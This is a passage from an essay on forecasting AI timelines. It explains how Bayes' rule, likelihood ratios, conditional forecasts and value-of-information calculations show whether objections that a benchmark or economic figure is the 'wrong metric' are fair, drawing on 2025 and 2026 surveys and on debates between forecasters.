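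Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, did not conclude that those results measure usefulness at work. He still says that models' inability to learn on the job holds back their productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a model like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But his quantity of interest changed. He argues that solving well-specified problems is only part of mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Mathematical proofs could therefore be a good target for forecasting AI research even though they are a poor one for forecasting office work. If he is right, sceptics can be correct that benchmarks are weak evidence about ordinary jobs and still be wrong to expect a long wait.

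### When a result should change our minds

The argument about metrics becomes clearer if we compare two views and write down the probability each gave to the result. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × (probability on the first view / probability on the second view).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result should not change our opinion of which view is right, however well or badly anyone scored. The wrong-metric objection amounts to the claim that the ratio is close to 1.

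Suppose the early view is that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and the late view is that this will take until at least 2045. We initially consider them equally likely. Here are two invented targets for the end of 2027, with the probability of "yes" under each view.

| Target | Early view | Late view | Our belief in the early view after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scores 90% on a spreadsheet benchmark | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
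| An AI closes the monthly accounts of 100 firms without correction | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

If the benchmark score reaches 90%, people with either view get an excellent Brier score, 0.0025 for the early view and 0.01 for the late one. But our belief in the early view rises only from 50% to 51%. A failure would change our belief more, but it is unlikely under either view. If an AI closes the accounts, our belief in the early view rises to 83%.

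When two views start out equally likely, learning the outcome changes our belief in each by an average of half the difference between the outcome's probabilities under the two views. The average change is 2.5 percentage points for the benchmark and 20 points for the accounts, so the accounts are eight times as informative by this measure.

The ratio depends on which views we compare. Someone who thought AI progress was about to stall might have given the benchmark score only a 20% chance. A "yes" would then favour the early view over the stall by 0.95/0.20, or almost 5 to 1. So a "yes" is good evidence against a stall, even though the benchmark barely helps us choose between early and late timelines.

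The joint essay shows how hard it can be to find a target on which opponents' forecasts differ. Both sides thought AI could match or beat experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both also expected AI to spread gradually until it could do virtually everything the best people can. High benchmark scores and a calm economy therefore give neither side much support. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

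A result can also contradict both sides' forecasts without favouring either side. Both expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem proved them wrong within a year. The solution would favour one side only if that side had given such a result a higher probability than the other did.

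The estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast probably did more to distinguish the views. Suppose the AI Futures Project's model had given that speed-up a 3% chance and a sceptic had given it 1%. Both probabilities are low, but if the estimate is right, it still triples the odds in favour of the project's view over the sceptic's.

### Early and late timelines in the 2025 survey

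Epoch AI split the respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It then compared the groups' scores on the five benchmark questions, where higher scores are better.

| Expected date | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

People with later dates did very slightly better on average, by 0.073 on a leaderboard where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, so if the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

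A high p-value does not prove that two groups are equal, so we worked backwards from it to an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between them. The interval runs from a lead of 0.09 for the early group to a lead of 0.24 for the late group. Even the ends of that interval are small compared with the differences between individuals, so the groups were about equally good at forecasting these benchmarks.

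However, people who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, which made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

A target that could have been informative can also produce an uninformative result. Suppose the early group's forecasts for FrontierMath centred on 45% and the late group's on 35%, and both followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual result, 40.7%, would favour the early group's forecasts by only 1.03 to 1. A result of 70% would have favoured them by almost 4 to 1.

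Survey respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The caution is justified because respondents who gave later dates were at least as accurate as those who gave earlier ones, so the same reasoning would suggest that the world is on track for the later dates instead.

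We would expect equal scores if Erdil is right that benchmarks are weak evidence about timelines, but also if benchmarks matter and the two groups differed too little to be told apart after one year. The late group was not very sceptical. Half of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the late group expected them between those dates. Hardly anyone shared Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of 50 years or more, so we cannot tell from the survey how people with that view would have scored.

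The comparison also covers only benchmarks. It doesn't show whether one group was better at predicting revenue, or which group is right about 2030.

### Telling a fair objection from an excuse

An objection to a target is more credible if it was made before the result was known. A forecaster who says in advance that a benchmark means little can't easily claim credit later for predicting it correctly. Waiting for the result lets a forecaster count the correct predictions and dismiss the wrong ones by objecting to the metric. If a forecaster gets five of ten predictions right and then excludes three of the failures this way, the success rate rises from 50% to 71%.

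An objection raised after the score is known can still be correct. For example, testers may discover only then that the model had seen the benchmark's answers. But the correction should apply to everyone who forecast that score, including those whose forecasts had looked more accurate because of the error.

The objection is more useful when it names a better target. Someone who says only that benchmarks don't measure real work protects a forecast from one test without offering another. Erdil proposed revenue as a target in April 2025, before the year's results were known. A comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan also named a test, saying he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

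The objection that a target is the wrong metric must apply to hits as well as misses, because anyone who treats a hit as support for a view must also treat a miss as evidence against it. In probability theory, our present belief in a view must equal the average of what we would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose we give a view a 50% chance of being true and a hit an 80% chance of happening. If a hit would raise our belief in the view to 55%, a miss must lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%.

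Erdil has criticised measures of current AI whether they implied fast or slow progress. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) disputes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the tasks that language models could already help with. Erdil argues that most of AI's economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do, so the estimate is probably far too low.

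A sceptical post on the blog Second Thoughts objected to the 65% grade that the AI Futures Project gave *AI 2027*. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and that by the project's own estimate the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

The blog made this objection after the project had published the grade, which counts against the objection. But the measure was already important to the scenario. In AXRP's interview, Lifland describes faster AI research as a central part of the scenario from its first year, with software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. The objection also names a specific alternative target, which makes it easy to check later.

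In a later check in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Anyone who counted the 17% against *AI 2027* should now count the new figure in its favour, making the same allowance for uncertainty in both estimates. The objection was fair, but it no longer supports the conclusion that reality is far behind the scenario.

The other side often objects that economic measures are the wrong metric for now. The *AI 2027* team members agreed in the joint essay that AI would spread gradually before it could do nearly everything, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. On that view, ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is not evidence against AGI around 2030.

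AI 2027's forecasters objected to GDP as a metric before the 2026 figures came out, and they have a better target in the speed-up of AI research, so their objection passes the first two tests. But AI 2027 also predicted that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, and an objection to GDP can't excuse that miss.

The third test is harder for them to pass because they use revenue. In August 2026, when AI companies were earning far more than most people had expected, the project began using revenue to forecast when coding would be automated. The project can consistently treat revenue as informative and GDP as uninformative, since AI makes up a much larger share of that revenue than of GDP. But if fast revenue growth makes the forecast date earlier, slow growth would have had to make it later. The project could remove any doubt by publishing the revenue figures that would lead it to expect a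 later date.

### Choosing questions before the result

Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on targets in advance. The most direct way is to ask rival camps for probabilities on many possible questions and keep the questions on which they disagree most. The two sides of the joint essay failed to find measures that would distinguish their views during their workshop, but they continued to work on such measures afterwards.

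Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about one event with a date. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an acceleration of AI research will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, the event would favour his view by 2.5 to 1 if it happened, and Erdil's by 1.6 to 1 if it didn't. Even a question at the centre of their dispute would leave considerable doubt about who was right, and they would have to wait two years for the answer.

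Their debate also produced predictions that would make poor test questions. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so he would presumably not be surprised by either, and a "yes" would do little to show whose view is more accurate.

Tests of messy, real-world work might better separate the *AI 2027* team's forecasts from Narayanan and Kapoor's. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean tasks and messy ones one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes early attempts to measure the gap, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The sample is tiny, but a forecasting question about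 these businesses' profits would cover abilities that a coding benchmark leaves out.

#### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Evaluators can use such forecasts to score predictions about the link between a target and the quantity of interest, which critics dispute when they call the target the wrong metric.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will pass a spreadsheet benchmark by 2027. If it does, one gives a 60% chance that AI will be doing most office work three years later, and the other gives 10%. If AI passes the benchmark, both score 0.01 on the first question, so those scores don't reflect their disagreement about office work. If AI isn't doing most office work three years later, they score 0.36 and 0.01 on the second question.

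Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He thinks people are sometimes right to change the test for AGI, because AI has passed several tests that once seemed sufficient and turned out not to be. That is a good reason to choose a harder test next time. But if he had recorded his prediction in 2020 with a probability of 100%, its Brier score would now be 1, the worst possible.

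Asking for the probability if the target is missed also helps. A forecaster who gives AI a 60% chance of being able to do office work whether or not it passes the benchmark is saying in advance that the benchmark is the wrong metric.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. The organisers have to cancel the question if the condition never occurs, and if it does occur, the rest of the question may take years to settle.

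#### Value of information

Organisers can also rate candidate questions by their value of information, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its work on conditional trees. For each candidate, a forecaster states the chance of a "yes" and what they would believe about the larger question after each answer.

One simple way to turn those answers into a number is to measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. In the earlier example, our uncertainty about the early view starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question about monthly accounts has a 30% chance of "yes", which would take us to 83%, and a 70% chance of "no", which would take us to 36%. Expected uncertainty afterwards, using unrounded figures, is

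0.3 × 0.139 + 0.7 × 0.230 = 0.202,

a reduction of 19%. The same calculation for the spreadsheet benchmark gives a reduction of 0.9%. Organisers with room for only one question should clearly choose the accounts.

These numbers depend on who supplies them. Someone who is already 99% sure of the late view will find almost every question uninformative, so organisers need answers from people on both sides. They should also publish the answers, because a forecaster who has publicly said that a result would change their mind will find it harder to dismiss that result later.

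#### The 2026 AI Digest survey

Organisers who cannot agree on one good target can use several that are likely to fail for different reasons. The AI Digest survey for 2026, designed with the AI Futures Project, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. The 2025 survey had no question on uplift.

Forecasts of all four measures from the same people could help show which version of the wrong-metric objection is correct. If benchmark scores rise quickly while uplift hardly changes, that would suggest the benchmarks never measured usefulness or that companies trained their models for them. If uplift rises first and revenue follows a year later, a time lag becomes more plausible.

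The project says it chose the developments it considers most important to track, which may not be the ones on which early and late timelines differ. All the questions are optional, so the people who forecast revenue may not be the same people who forecast benchmarks. Graders can reduce that problem by comparing only people who answered both. They could learn more if future surveys included a few conditional questions, such as the chance that uplift will exceed a given level if benchmark scores exceed a given level.
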